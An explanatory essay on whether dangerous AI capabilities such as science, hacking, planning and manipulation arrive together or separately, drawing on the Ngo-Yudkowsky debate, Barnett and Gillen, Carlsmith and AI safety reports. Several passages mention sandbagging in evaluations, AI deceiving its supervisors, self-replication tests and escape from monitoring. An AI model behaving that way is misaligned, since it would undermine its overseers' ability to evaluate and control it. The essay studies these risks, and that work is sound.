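# Do AI capabilities arrive separately or together, and in what order do the dangerous ones come?

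## What the question is and why the order matters

General-purpose AI systems, such as chatbots and the software agents built on them, can write code, answer biology questions, argue a case and plan a sequence of steps. Some of these abilities could cause large-scale harm if people misused them, or if a system used them for ends nobody intended. Researchers call these dangerous capabilities, and the usual examples are hacking, weapons biology, manipulation and automated AI research. AI safety researchers disagree about how such capabilities arrive. Some expect them one at a time, in an order that developers can foresee or even choose, while others expect them more or less together.

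Two imagined histories show why the answer matters. In a science-first history, AI systems spend six or seven years discovering drugs and proving open theorems while remaining poor at manipulating people and at carrying out plans against opponents. In an all-at-once history, AI systems make the same discoveries, and within months they can also deceive and outmanoeuvre the people who run them.

In the science-first history, safety researchers have time to use AI scientists to work on controlling later systems, and to check the results before relying on them. Governments can address the dangers one at a time, starting with those from science itself, since a system that designs medicines may also help someone design a pathogen. Developers can hold back the training that produces skill at manipulation with little loss of scientific ability. Most of these advantages disappear in the all-at-once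 history, where people get little further warning after the first great discovery. Testers have to look for every dangerous capability as soon as one appears, and safeguards against a manipulative system have to be ready before anyone has encountered one. A government that wanted to avoid the danger would have to slow general progress, including the development of medicines.

In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk on why AI abilities are so uneven, Toner considers protective uses of AI, such as automated safety research and defence against cyber or biological attack. If progress is uneven, she argues, people should push these uses as hard as they can now, in the hope that they become some of the things AI does best. If progress is even, it might make sense to wait for better AI. But this assumes that waiting is safe. If all abilities rise together, an AI system that is finally good enough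 to do safety research may also be good enough to mislead its supervisors, which leaves little time to use it. Uneven progress could also be dangerous, if AI gets better at hacking sooner than at safety research.

### The two views

On the shared-ability view, skills that look different depend on one general problem-solving ability and improve together. On the separable-skills view, each skill depends on its own data and training, so one can arrive well before another. Ngo and Yudkowsky, two writers on AI risk, leaned towards opposite sides when they debated the question in September 2021.

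A model's performance on a task depends partly on general ability and partly on specific ability, meaning whatever general ability doesn't account for. The disagreement is over how much each contributes. If general ability were all that mattered, you could work out a model's performance on every task from a single number, and a model that had never read any chemistry would do as well at chemistry as its general ability allowed. If tasks shared no abilities, a model's grasp of English could not help it in both law and history.

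In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) describe a position in between. They picture general ability as a floor, with particular skills rising above it as spikes. They argue that a forecaster who tracks only the floor can miss a spike, but that a higher floor is still a warning because it helps specialised skills develop. They expect the unevenness to last, but allow that a sufficiently advanced system could teach itself to overcome its weak spots.

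### Three meanings of "together"

The claim that AI abilities arrive together can be about scores, the inside of a model, or the effects of training. People often mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

Models that do well on a test of mathematics may also do well on tests of law or coding, so that the scores correlate across models. Scores can correlate even when separate systems produce them. Suppose that many developers each train two separate programs, one for mathematics and one for persuasion, and sell the pair as a single product. Richer developers buy more data and computing power for both. If budget accounts for nine tenths of the variation in each score, and luck (independent between the two programs) accounts for the rest, the scores will correlate at about 0.9, even though neither program contributes to the other's performance. Factor analysis, the standard method for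 condensing such correlations, would find a strong common dimension in these products too, because it uses only the scores.

A shared mechanism means that one model uses the same internal machinery for many tasks. For example, whatever keeps track of a long argument might be used in both a proof and a sales pitch. To establish this, researchers have to look inside the model, or disable parts of it and see what fails. But a shared mechanism does not guarantee that training on proofs will improve the pitch. The shared part may already be good enough, and the pitch may be weak because the model knows too little about customers, which proofs don't teach. Training on proofs could even specialize the shared part for mathematics and make the pitch worse.

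Transfer is improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another. Researchers can test for it by training one copy of a model on extra mathematics, leaving a second copy alone, and comparing the two at persuasion. Of the three claims, this one is closest to what a forecaster needs, but it doesn't mean that capabilities arrive together. If every ten points gained in mathematics bring two points in persuasion, transfer is real, but mathematics can still stay years ahead of persuasion.

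### How models gain abilities and how people measure them

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make a general-purpose model in stages. During pretraining, they feed a neural network (a web of simple processing units whose connections training adjusts) billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound over weeks or months. The network picks up patterns in the examples and the relations between those patterns. Developers can filter the examples, for instance to remove dangerous knowledge, but they do not teach skills one by one at this stage.

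Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and is more selective. The model attempts tasks, and the training procedure rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Human raters may judge the outputs, but in mathematics and programming a computer can check whether an answer is right or a program runs. Morris and colleagues suggest that more or different pretraining data may make a model's abilities more even, while rewards on checkable tasks may make them more uneven. They offer this as a possibility to investigate and report no experiment on it. It still helps to explain the disagreement, because someone who thinks mainly of pretraining will find the shared-ability view natural, while someone who thinks of reinforcement learning in mathematics will lean towards the view that capabilities arrive separately.

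A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. A score will be too high if the model's training data included the questions, and too low if testers prompt the model badly or withhold tools it could have used. Elicitation is the work of bringing out what a model can do, through prompting, tools and further training, so that its score isn't too low. If testers spend three months eliciting hacking and an afternoon eliciting persuasion, hacking can seem to arrive first even if it didn't.

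A threshold is the level of ability at which a given use or harm becomes possible, and the order of arrival is the sequence in which AI systems cross the thresholds of different capabilities. Bengio and colleagues define the related term "risk threshold" as a limit between acceptable and unacceptable risk that triggers particular precautions. A company can move that limit by rewriting a policy, but this doesn't change the level of ability at which a model would enable a novice to make a weapon. Some thresholds are also higher than others, so even a model that improved at the same rate in everything would cross them at different times.

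Capability is what a system can do when people set it up and prompt it well, whether or not it tends to do it. In their account of how people might lose control of AI, Bengio and colleagues say a system would need both the ability to undermine control and a propensity to use that ability against human intentions. They describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent was still able to find its way, but training had taught it to go to the wrong place.

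Models also sometimes have abilities they do not show. Bengio and colleagues use the word "sandbagging" for when a system performs below its real ability in an evaluation, possibly to avoid restrictions. So if a chatbot never manipulates its users, that is only weak evidence that it can't. When a person misuses a system, the person supplies the intention and the system needs only the ability. The dispute over order is about capability, although the danger in a particular case also depends on what the system tends to do.

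### Which abilities are at issue

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) lists three properties of the systems that worry him most. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion and manipulation, and strategy in business, war or politics. Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means that this model is broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. A strategically aware system could work out, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off.

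Existing machines have some of these properties without the others. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, plans its moves, but its model of the world covers only the board, so Carlsmith counts it as a planner with no strategic awareness. Writing an excellent business plan on request does not by itself make a language model a planner, because it would have to choose its outputs to promote objectives. Translation and protein classification did not seem to him to require either property, at least at the performance levels systems had reached by then.

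The dispute over shared and separable abilities therefore raises two questions about Carlsmith's list: whether research, hacking and persuasion improve together within advanced capability, and whether skill at any of them brings planning and strategic awareness. He thinks that specialised systems without planning or strategic awareness might do much of the work in an automated economy. But he also expects pressure towards systems that have both, because they are useful in many tasks, training a strategically aware planner may be the most efficient way to get certain skills, and the two properties may emerge as by-products of sophistication.

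Carlsmith's phrase "some set of tasks" makes the first condition easier to meet than it looks. A system that surpassed everyone at science but was hopeless at persuasion would satisfy it. He deliberately set a low bar and grants that some systems above it might not be very threatening. This could be because, as Bengio and colleagues explain, a system would have to combine several capabilities in sequence, over long periods and outside the laboratory, to escape control. A harm that requires several abilities becomes possible only when the last of them arrives. Bengio and colleagues also reproduce tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute of skills that a system would need to copy itself and keep running without help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both since overtaken by newer models, did well at obtaining computing power but were less consistent on the other tasks.

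### Observations that would favour each view

Simultaneous arrival is, by itself, poor evidence that capabilities depend on a shared ability. Developers train their models on mathematics, code, conversation and much else, so even unrelated abilities would improve together. Cases where a developer neglected an ability are more informative. Suppose a developer trains a model hard on mathematics and code and hardly at all on persuasion. If the model still becomes much more persuasive, that supports the shared-ability view. The evidence would favor separable skills if several generations of such models got no better at persuasion and careful elicitation found no hidden improvement.

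Another test is to try removing a skill from a model. If hacking draws on the same ability as ordinary programming, removing it should make the model worse at programming too. Removing it without that damage would favour the view that the two are separable. The test has to target a skill rather than particular facts, because both views allow a model to lose facts about viruses and keep its general ability.

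If skills are separable, companies with different training priorities should cross capability thresholds in different orders. If ability is mostly shared, they should cross them in similar orders, with short gaps between one threshold and the next. A model's general level should also predict its score on a new test that nobody prepared it for.

One can also ask whether the profiles of models are evening out. Morris and colleagues propose an index for this. For each task *i* they take the model's score *x*, subtract the human average *μ* and divide by the human standard deviation *σ*, a measure of how widely people's scores spread:

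*z*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ) / *σ*ᵢ

The index is the standard deviation of a model's results across all tasks, after each result is capped, for example at 3 in either direction. It is zero when the model beats people, or trails them, by the same amount on every task. On the shared-ability view, the index should fall from one generation of models to the next, and a lasting rise would favour separable skills.

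The worked example compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, on a mathematics competition (AIME 2025) and a set of visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1). The mathematics result went from 1.99 to 2.29 and the puzzle result from −1.02 to 0.47, so the index fell from 1.50 to 0.91. This illustrates the method, but two tasks are too few to support a conclusion. The fall is also partly due to the limited range of the mathematics test. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 14.25 out of 15, and a perfect score would have raised its result only to 2.50, so there was almost no room for the mathematics result to move further above the puzzle result. The cap can also lower the index, which is zero once a model is more than three standard deviations above people at every task, even if the model is far better at hacking than at anything else.

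## The argument that science, planning and manipulation share one ability

Ngo and Yudkowsky held their debate in writing on 5 and 8 September 2021. The moderator was Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky later asked people who summarised the exchange not to present any one point as his main argument. He had different conversations with different people, he explained, depending on where each of them got stuck. Several of his replies to Ngo nevertheless fit together as a case for the shared-ability view:

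1. Hard tasks in different fields have a common structure. Each is a search for actions whose consequences score well by some standard. A chemist looks for reactions that yield a drug, a general for moves that weaken an enemy, and a con artist for words that get a signature.
2. A hard task contains many subproblems. Overlapping methods that work on all of them are easier to come upon than a separate solution to each, so training will usually produce the overlapping methods first.
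3. Methods that general will also work, with small changes, on hard tasks that were not part of the training.
4. A system that far surpasses people at science is therefore close to surpassing them at strategic planning and manipulation, even if nobody trained it for either.

The two debaters called general methods of this kind deep problem-solving patterns. They contrasted these with shallow patterns, which a system memorises in large numbers and which fail on examples slightly outside its training. Yudkowsky insisted that he was describing what happens by default. Ngo summarised him as claiming that it will be very hard to confine a general search to one area, but Yudkowsky changed the wording to say that he didn't currently see how to do it.

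### Red cars and blue cars

To illustrate how closely different skills are related, Yudkowsky told Ngo that it is very hard to build a system that drives red cars well but would need more than a few alterations to drive blue ones. Steering, braking and reading the road don't depend on the car's color, so training on red cars produces the ability to drive blue cars whether or not the developer wants it. The developer can still train the system to refuse to drive blue cars, but this changes what the system tends to do and leaves the ability in place.

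This illustrates two inseparable skills, but it can't show that science and manipulation are inseparable too. They might be more like driving a car and flying a helicopter, which both take good eyesight and quick reactions but still require separate lessons. To decide which comparison fits, we need to know what science and manipulation have in common.

Yudkowsky replied that people who lack this knowledge predictably think human activities are more separate than they are, because they don't know what reasoning those activities share. He argued that people prove theorems by reusing reasoning that first served for making stone tools and dealing with one another. Ngo said that people also tend to make the opposite mistake, lumping different human abilities together as long as nobody knows how they work. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that someone who knew nothing of eyes and ears, or of the separate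 brain areas that serve them, would be more inclined to assume that any thinking creature must both see and hear.

So not knowing the mechanism is no guide to which way to correct your estimate. Yudkowsky thought he did know what the tasks shared, but he said he had had little luck explaining it and suspected that most people would need to work through exercises to see it. Anyone who doesn't already see the resemblance needs other evidence of it.

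### Why a research plan has to contain a reasoner

Yudkowsky used the idea of search broadly. He took a person's ability to find food in different environments as a sign that something inside them is looking for movements that end in food. A cat counts too, even if it never pictures a plan, because each missed mouse slightly adjusts its brain in favour of catching mice. With so broad a meaning, it is easy to agree that hard tasks involve search but harder to conclude that they share any machinery, since a cat can hunt very well without being able to design a trap.

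Soares gave a reason to expect research to require a more general ability. Commenting on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a post by Raemon (2022) about plans for curing cancer, he argued that the world is too large and chaotic for anyone to write out such a plan in full beforehand. Suppose a project consists of twenty successive experiments, each with three possible results, and the right next step depends on all the results so far. A plan that covered every case would have to provide for 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, sequences of results. The plan can be much shorter if it includes an instruction such as "look at the result and work out what to test next", but then whoever follows it has to be able to reason about experiments. Asking an AI system only to write plans therefore doesn't remove the need for a reasoner, because a workable plan has to include one.

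Other commenters tested the point on chess. Richard Korzekwa suggested that a short set of instructions might let him beat a particular expert at least once, by exploiting some habit that nobody had noticed. ShardPhoenix, a casual player, replied that chess depends so much on calculating ahead that no instructions would let a beginner beat even a moderately good opponent. Soares accepted that one could plausibly compress a chess plan without including a full reasoner, and said he had oversimplified. His point is still useful as a reason to ask how much thinking a plan leaves to whoever carries it out.

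*Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* (Barnett and Gillen, 2024) develops a fuller version of the argument. Barnett and Gillen worked at MIRI but gave their own views. They restrict the argument to what they call hard tasks, on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer. There are an enormous number of ways to attempt such a task, and very few succeed. People can describe the result they want but not the steps to it. The obstacles are new, and overcoming them takes many different skills. Someone designing a fusion rocket, for example, may have to test a supplier's steel and then renegotiate the contract or find another supplier.

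A system can't memorise a strategy for every obstacle, because there is no limit to how many might come up. It is cheaper, Barnett and Gillen argue, for the system to store a description of the result it is after and work out a strategy when it meets an obstacle. They express the idea of a goal that concerns only results as an inequality:

MI(*a*; *g* | *s*) ≤ *ε*

Here *a* stands for the system's early actions, *s* for the later state of the world, *g* for whether the system achieved its goal, and *ε* for a small number. MI, or mutual information, measures how much learning one thing tells you about another. The inequality means that once you know the later state of the world, learning what the system did earlier tells you almost nothing more about whether it achieved its goal. The goal of curing a patient's cancer meets this condition, since success depends on the patient's later health.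 A rule such as "always act kindly" doesn't, because you have to look at the actions to know whether the system followed it.

Barnett and Gillen claim only that a system capable of hard tasks will come close to pursuing results in this sense. In a 2023 essay, *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Soares similarly treated acting as though one wants something as a matter of degree. He argued that the more a system's performance depends on making long plans and revising them when something unexpected happens, the more it will act this way.

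The inequality defines the pursuit of results, but it doesn't show that one mechanism works in both a laboratory and a negotiation. Barnett and Gillen base that claim on the variety of the obstacles. They reason that a system that has overcome a hundred obstacles can probably overcome another of roughly the same kind. Some of the obstacles in managing a large project would certainly involve people. But haggling with a steel supplier differs from deceiving one's own supervisors, so the argument depends on how broadly "the same kind" is interpreted.

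### Where shallow patterns are enough

In a comment on Raemon's post, Ngo challenged the argument by replacing the cancer cure with other tasks, including beating a chess grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous open problem in mathematics), founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the United States. The argument has the same form each time, yet it clearly fails for chess, because programs beat grandmasters without being able to do anything else. Ngo asked what makes curing cancer different. Another commenter, DaemonicSigil, answered that a task is safer the easier it is and the more isolated it is from the real world. Ngo found this sensible but asked why the danger should begin at the difficulty of curing cancer rather than at half or ten times that difficulty.

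Protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, shows how hard it is to tell in advance how much general intelligence a task requires. Yudkowsky recalled saying in 2008 that a superintelligence could solve it, which some people questioned at the time. AlphaFold 2, a specialised Google DeepMind program, then predicted protein shapes with great accuracy despite having little or no general intelligence. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he could not have foreseen this happening when it did, with so little general ability.

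He still thought that designing molecular machines would take kinds of thinking that protein folding doesn't. He allowed that memorised patterns might be enough to produce a brilliant designer of such machines with no grasp of people. He considered this one of the more plausible lucky outcomes, but he did not expect it. Barnett and Gillen also concede that an AI system can write relatively simple code and be both useful and safe. The argument for a general search is therefore stronger for projects that run for years and keep meeting new obstacles than for a bounded problem with a clear test of success.

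### Hanson's many domains

The claim that training produces one set of methods, rather than a separate set for each field, goes back to a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson about how AI would advance. As Yudkowsky recalled to Ngo, Hanson thought that developers would have to train AI in many specific domains, with little carrying over from one to the next. Yudkowsky answered that people have a visual cortex for seeing and a cerebellar cortex that helps control movement, but can design cars without a "Car Design Cortex".

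By 2021 Yudkowsky believed that his own predictions had not gone far enough. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had a simpler architecture than the ones he had defended against Hanson, and it generalised more widely. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence for Yudkowsky's view over Hanson's. But he thought it was also evidence against Yudkowsky on another point, because it could do a fair amount of reasoning without being much of an agent.

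Later language models strengthen the case against separate modules, because developers use one network to write code, summarise contracts and answer questions about chemistry without building a module for each. They are weaker evidence against Hanson's position, which Yudkowsky described as a claim about training. A single network could be just as versatile if it learned chemistry, law and code mostly from separate examples of each, so abilities that a developer has neglected are a better test. Yudkowsky also acknowledged that he may have made a mistake in 2008. AI capabilities grew a great deal without AI systems improving themselves, a possibility he had perhaps been too busy answering Hanson to consider.

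Yudkowsky's other example of general methods was human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who were better at chipping flint and outwitting one another, and the brains that resulted can also build nuclear power stations. In the history he sketched, competition made people better at modelling other people. They could then use the same skill to model themselves, which helped to make their intelligence more general.

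Ngo replied that genes, unlike neural networks, can carry so little knowledge that each person has to learn about the world afresh, which favours the ability to handle new tasks. Yudkowsky agreed that this limit helped to explain why people generalise. It also weakens the analogy between evolution and AI training, since a neural network can store a huge number of specific solutions in training and has less need of a general one. Ngo also uses this difference to argue that AI could have a comparative advantage in science.

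### From proofs to experiments

Yudkowsky thought some hard tasks were closer to taking power than others. He told Ngo that a system that becomes superhuman at proving theorems might be relatively slow to generalise to other things. Mathematicians do pursue goals, since they prove smaller results on the way to larger ones, but a formal proof need not refer to anything outside mathematics. Yudkowsky and Ngo together named three features that bring science closer to taking power.

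A scientific theory has to convince other scientists, whereas a computer can check a formal proof line by line. A system rewarded for human approval therefore benefits from knowing what people find convincing. Barnett and Gillen argue that the skills for explaining something to people are almost the same as those for misleading them. A good teacher learns which analogies persuade a student and which subjects the student knows least about, and a deceiver could use the same knowledge.

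Scientists form hypotheses about the real world, so an AI scientist has to model that world to some extent. The model might come to include people, and even the system itself. Scientists also plan experiments. A good experiment is an action whose result depends on which hypothesis is right, so to find one, a system has to predict the consequences of its possible actions. It would need the same kind of prediction to work out how to obtain money or allies.

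Ngo replied that these features come in degrees. A file of measurements from a particle collider is very different from the sights and sounds that reach a body moving through the world, and good science takes much less influence over events than running a company does. Yudkowsky partly agreed, saying that a system that only analysed data others had collected would be more dangerous than a theorem-prover but maybe less dangerous than one that ran its own experiments. He denied that the amount of influence was what mattered, and drew an analogy with asking someone in the sixteenth century for an mRNA vaccine. One dose would be about as hard to supply as a million, because the difficulty lies in acquiring the means to make any.

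The vaccine comparison works if planning is hard to learn but, once learned, easy to apply at any scale. Ngo described a hypothetical AI scientist for which this would be false. Its developers train it on experiments lasting a few hours or days, and it interprets data very well. But when they leave it running for a month, it forgets what it is doing, because nothing in its training rewarded long-term memory.

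Yudkowsky granted that an obvious way to reduce the danger is to limit how much a system can attend to at once and raise the limit only as far as the job requires. He didn't think this would make the system safe, because information about earlier events could get past the limit through whatever the system stored. He recalled that Transformer-XL, an earlier language model, had trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then handled about 4,000. Ngo found a tenfold extension unsurprising, and Yudkowsky said a hundredfold one would not surprise him either. If the same held for working time, a system trained on eight-hour tasks could handle tasks lasting two working weeks with a tenfold extension, or twenty with a hundredfold one. A developer relying on short training tasks to prevent long plans would want to know which figure was right.

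### Close to an ability, but without it

A system can be close to an ability without having it. Yudkowsky acknowledged this with the example of a system that drives red cars, which may never have driven a blue one and may need a few alterations before it can. How long that takes depends on the alterations. If any competitor could make them in a month, there would be little time to benefit from a system that was good only at science. If they required thousands of records of successful manipulation that nobody had collected, they could take years.

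Yudkowsky mostly expected AI to spend less than five years at a roughly human level before someone could scale it up enough to destroy the world. Five years would be a short time for a civilisation to prepare, but long enough for a great deal of research. He also said it was perhaps possible for a system to be superhuman at designing molecular machines without being superhuman at understanding and manipulating people, "but not by default".

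Two tasks can also depend on the same ability but require different amounts of it. Barnett and Gillen point out that research and escape from human control both require working out how complicated systems behave from limited, indirect evidence. They expect escape to be extremely difficult, but doubt that it will be much harder than the research people want from such a system. They accept, however, that close monitoring and logging make escape harder without slowing research nearly as much. Guarding a system well can therefore raise the level of ability it needs to escape, even if it uses the same ability for research.

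### Ability without an aim

Ngo also distinguished between solving problems and using the solutions to get what one wants. He imagined a system that receives a hypothetical situation and a goal, and writes out a plan. The system reasons about consequences but isn't trying to bring any of them about. Yudkowsky agreed that such a system was conceivable and might be somewhat safer, but he thought people would overestimate the difference, because the same system becomes dangerous as soon as someone describes the real situation to it and carries out its plan. Soares observed that describing a plan is still different from executing it. Yudkowsky agreed, but said that a single line of code outside the system could be enough to get the plan executed.

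This exchange does not affect the shared-ability view, since the order of arrival concerns what systems can do, not what they aim at. Ngo's distinction matters more for the claim that an AI scientist would try to take power. Anyone making that claim needs a separate argument about what training leads systems to pursue. Barnett and Gillen provide one. They argue that developers train a system by responding to its behaviour, and that many different goals would produce the same behaviour during training.

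### Yudkowsky's doubt about scaling

In 2021 Yudkowsky suspected that developers would not reach general AI just by adding layers to models like GPT-3. He thought that GPT-3 worked by combining a vast number of shallow patterns, and that its training had not reached deep enough ones. He also noted that MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays board and video games, could be made stronger by letting it search for longer, but that GPT-3 had no such setting. He expected the systems that became dangerous to have one, and so to look different from GPT-3, though he said he could be wrong.

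Developers have since done more than add layers. They also use reinforcement learning after pretraining and train models to reason at length before answering. Users can often choose how much reasoning to pay for, so language models now have a version of the dial. By 2026 these models had far surpassed GPT-3 in both mathematics and programming, which makes it less likely that a very different kind of system will reach general AI first. Yudkowsky's narrower doubt, about scaling alone, has not been cleanly tested, because developers stopped relying on it.

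The order of arrival depends on why these models succeed. Training may have produced deep patterns, in which case a model that does original research should be close to skilled planning and manipulation. Or shallow patterns may go much further than Yudkowsky thought, and then a model could be a superb programmer and remain a clumsy manipulator for years. The unevenness of present models fits both explanations. *The Problem* says that weak AI systems should show a strange mixture of subhuman and superhuman skills, while strong ones should fall well outside the human range. Someone who holds the shared-ability view can therefore explain an uneven model by calling it weak, but that explanation becomes harder to accept as models take on longer and less familiar research.

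## The argument that training decides which ability comes first

Ngo's case for a science-first order begins with human history. Our ancestors spent their lives surviving in harsh surroundings and competing with one another, and hardly any of them did anything like research. He reasoned from this to an order of arrival:

1. Evolution favoured people who were good at gaining power over their surroundings and over each other. It did very little to favour people who were good at science.
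2. The best human scientists are therefore a fairly easy target for a machine to beat, and the best human power-seekers are a harder one.
3. Developers give AI different tasks from those that evolution gave people. In 2021 these were mostly predicting text and answering questions, which require little pursuit of long-term goals.
4. AI may therefore surpass the best people at science while it is still worse than people at gaining power.

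Yudkowsky accepted the second step in a "certain broad sense". But he repeated his warning about hidden resemblances, and expected people to overestimate how far a developer can push science without getting the ability to take power. The two disagreed more about the size of the gap than its direction.

The second step resembles Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers match adults at intelligence tests more easily than they match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* uses the idea to explain why computers beat people by less at chess than at multiplication. Chess involves strategic patterns that human brains read reasonably well. Science is hard to classify this way because evolution didn't prepare people to find patterns in a table of measurements, but it did prepare them to win arguments and attract allies, and scientists do a lot of both.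 Ngo's second step is therefore more convincing for some parts of science than for others.

He also argued that because chimpanzees' brains are very similar to ours and the two lineages separated fairly recently, people probably don't think in a fundamentally different way. He attributed our success to bigger brains, small changes in motivation and attention that help us learn from others, and growing up in a rich culture. On this account, chimpanzees have a fair amount of general intelligence that evolution never directed at science. An AI system that had only learned to answer questions might be about as bad at running things in the world as a chimpanzee is at research.

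Beth Barnes, another researcher in the discussion, doubted the analogy. She thought predicting the world and influencing it might have far more in common than life in a chimpanzee troop has with laboratory work. Ngo replied that Yudkowsky's argument required predicting and influencing to have even more in common than that.

### Better at science without being narrow

Ngo's argument allows for an AI system with general abilities. In the comments on Raemon's post about plans for curing cancer, he rejected the labels "dumb" and "narrow" in favour of "having a strong comparative advantage in X (versus humans)". He asked readers to imagine watching evolution and wondering whether the first animals to take over the world would already have solved the Riemann hypothesis. Humans took over without solving it. Their intelligence is general, but it suits building civilisations better than mathematics.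 Ngo expected an AI capable of groundbreaking science to be general too, by the standards of the time, and hoped that it would be comparatively bad at taking over.

Another commenter, MichaelStJules, pointed out that people may have left the hypothesis unsolved because few cared about it. Comparing the difficulty of the two feats would require imagining one history in which mathematics was humanity's main goal and another in which conquest was. Similarly, if an AI company spends ten times as much on mathematics as on negotiation, the order in which its models master them reflects its budget as well as the difficulty of the tasks.

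A comparative advantage can also stop protecting people even if it lasts forever. Suppose the best people score 1 at both science and gaining power, while an AI system scores 1 at science and 0.25 at gaining power. If both of the system's scores double every year, its science score will always be four times its score for gaining power, but it will match the best people at gaining power in two years. Ngo accepted this limit, writing that at some point systems will be able to take over easily even if it isn't what they do best. His argument concerns the first systems that can do some task people badly need done.

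He added that "agency" means something close to a comparative advantage in taking over the world. That makes it nearly true by definition that an AI with a comparative advantage in science is less agentic than a person. The claim that training will produce such an AI, however, could turn out false.

### From chess to the galaxy

Ngo listed tasks that could replace "cure cancer" in the argument for danger. With curing cancer included, the tasks are, in order, beating a chess grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company, curing cancer, founding a ten-trillion-dollar company, taking over the United States, solving the alignment problem (how to make AI systems pursue what people intend) and taking over the galaxy. He thought the argument clearly failed for chess, very likely failed for the poem and probably failed for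 the Riemann hypothesis, but he was willing to concede that it worked for the galaxy. He wanted the other side to explain at which of the five tasks in between the first system able to do it becomes dangerous, and why at that one.

Zvi, another commenter, argued that even chess can be dangerous, because a powerful general AI told to be the best player might gather resources and attack its rivals. Ngo agreed with nearly all of this but said it was very little evidence, since such an AI would probably misbehave whatever task it received. The words "first system" also exclude Zvi's example, because the first machine to beat a grandmaster was only a chess program.

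DaemonicSigil, who had suggested that danger depends on a task's difficulty and its isolation from the real world, later argued that the danger of one item, earning a billion dollars, depends on how it is done. A specialised program might do it by playing the stock market. But a system that has to run a company making a real product in an industry full of competitors must be able to outwit people, and it could then easily realise that it could outwit its makers. The commenter added that a system might realise this and still be too weak to win.

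In the same discussion under Raemon's post, Garrett Baker made a similar point about medicine. Programmers can build a safe chess machine because they can describe every possible state of the board and say exactly what counts as winning. Some part of cancer research might be small enough to treat the same way. Predicting which molecules will stick to a given protein may be one such part, but running a hospital trial is not. So how dangerous each item on Ngo's list is depends on how a system does it.

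Yudkowsky was comfortable with the idea of an AI solving the Riemann hypothesis before any catastrophe, but not with one designing molecular machinery. Ngo found it suspicious that Einstein can do the things on the far side of Yudkowsky's line but most people can't. Yudkowsky usually treats the gap between Einstein and a village idiot as tiny compared with the range of possible minds, but he had told Ngo in September 2021 that this was one of the rare cases where the gap made a structural difference. Someone who shares his usual view needs to explain why the line should fall within such a small gap.

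It is also uncertain where the ability to kill everyone falls in the order. Ngo thought it an open question whether solving alignment is harder than killing everyone. Zack M. Davis replied that killing everyone should be easy, because people can live only within a limited range of conditions. If he is right, an AI system could be bad at politics and still be able to kill everyone, and people's skill at social competition would protect them less than Ngo's argument assumes.

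### An agent that forgets what it is doing

Ngo illustrated the argument with a hypothetical AI scientist that loses track of its work when left running for a month. If a system is trained only on tasks that last hours, remembering last month's work never improves its results, so training does not reward that ability, however well the system reasons over an afternoon. Ngo expected the same to be true of self-awareness. He also thought that a chief executive needs long-term memory, motivation and the ability to monitor their own thinking much more than a mathematician does.

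Ngo suggested that developers might not have to impose such limits by hand, because they could train agents where a long attention span brings no benefit. Yudkowsky replied that Transformer-XL had handled texts much longer than those it was trained on. They had disagreed similarly about self-awareness earlier in the conversation. Yudkowsky thought that a system built for science might learn to model itself by accident, especially if that were even slightly useful for its work. Ngo thought this unlikely without strong pressure from training, since evolution had built self-modelling deeply into almost every organism.

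Carl Shulman, who also commented on the debate, described an effect that could make an agent more coherent with no special training in memory. He observed that a lower rate of error at each step can have a disproportionate effect on long chains of reasoning. In the simplest case, a project has *n* steps, every step must succeed, and each does so independently with probability *p*. The chance of finishing is then

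*P* = *p*ⁿ

An agent that completes each step with probability *p* = 0.99 finishes a hundred-step project 37 per cent of the time. Raising *p* to 0.999 increases that to 90 per cent, and in a thousand-step project it increases the chance of finishing from about 0.004 per cent to 37 per cent. An observer might conclude that the agent had learned to manage long projects, when it had only become more reliable at each step.

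The formula leaves out noticing and repairing mistakes, which may be a skill that requires training. The length of task that models can complete, called their time horizon, has grown a great deal since 2021. We can't tell from this growth which explanation is right, because developers were making models more accurate and training them on longer tasks at the same time.

### Training for tasks or for generality

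In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), published a year before the debate, Ngo distinguished two ways of building capable AI. In the task-based approach, developers train a system on the job they want it to do. In the generalisation-based approach, they train it broadly and rely on it to handle new jobs with little or no further training. According to Analytics Vidhya's *Artificial General Intelligence Safety*, a summary of Ngo's ideas, he saw these as parts of a range. His example was AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself and then competed with people. Playing itself and playing people can be counted as one task, or as two tasks with generalisation from the first to the second.

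This distinction is a problem for the science-first order. The task-based approach suits driving and protein structure because a car company can record millions of hours of driving and protein researchers have large databases of known shapes, but nobody has millions of examples of founding a new field of science. If original research requires a system that generalises broadly, leaving manipulation out of the system's training tasks isn't enough to keep it from learning to manipulate people. For science to come first, the system's general training must also carry over to research much better than to manipulation.

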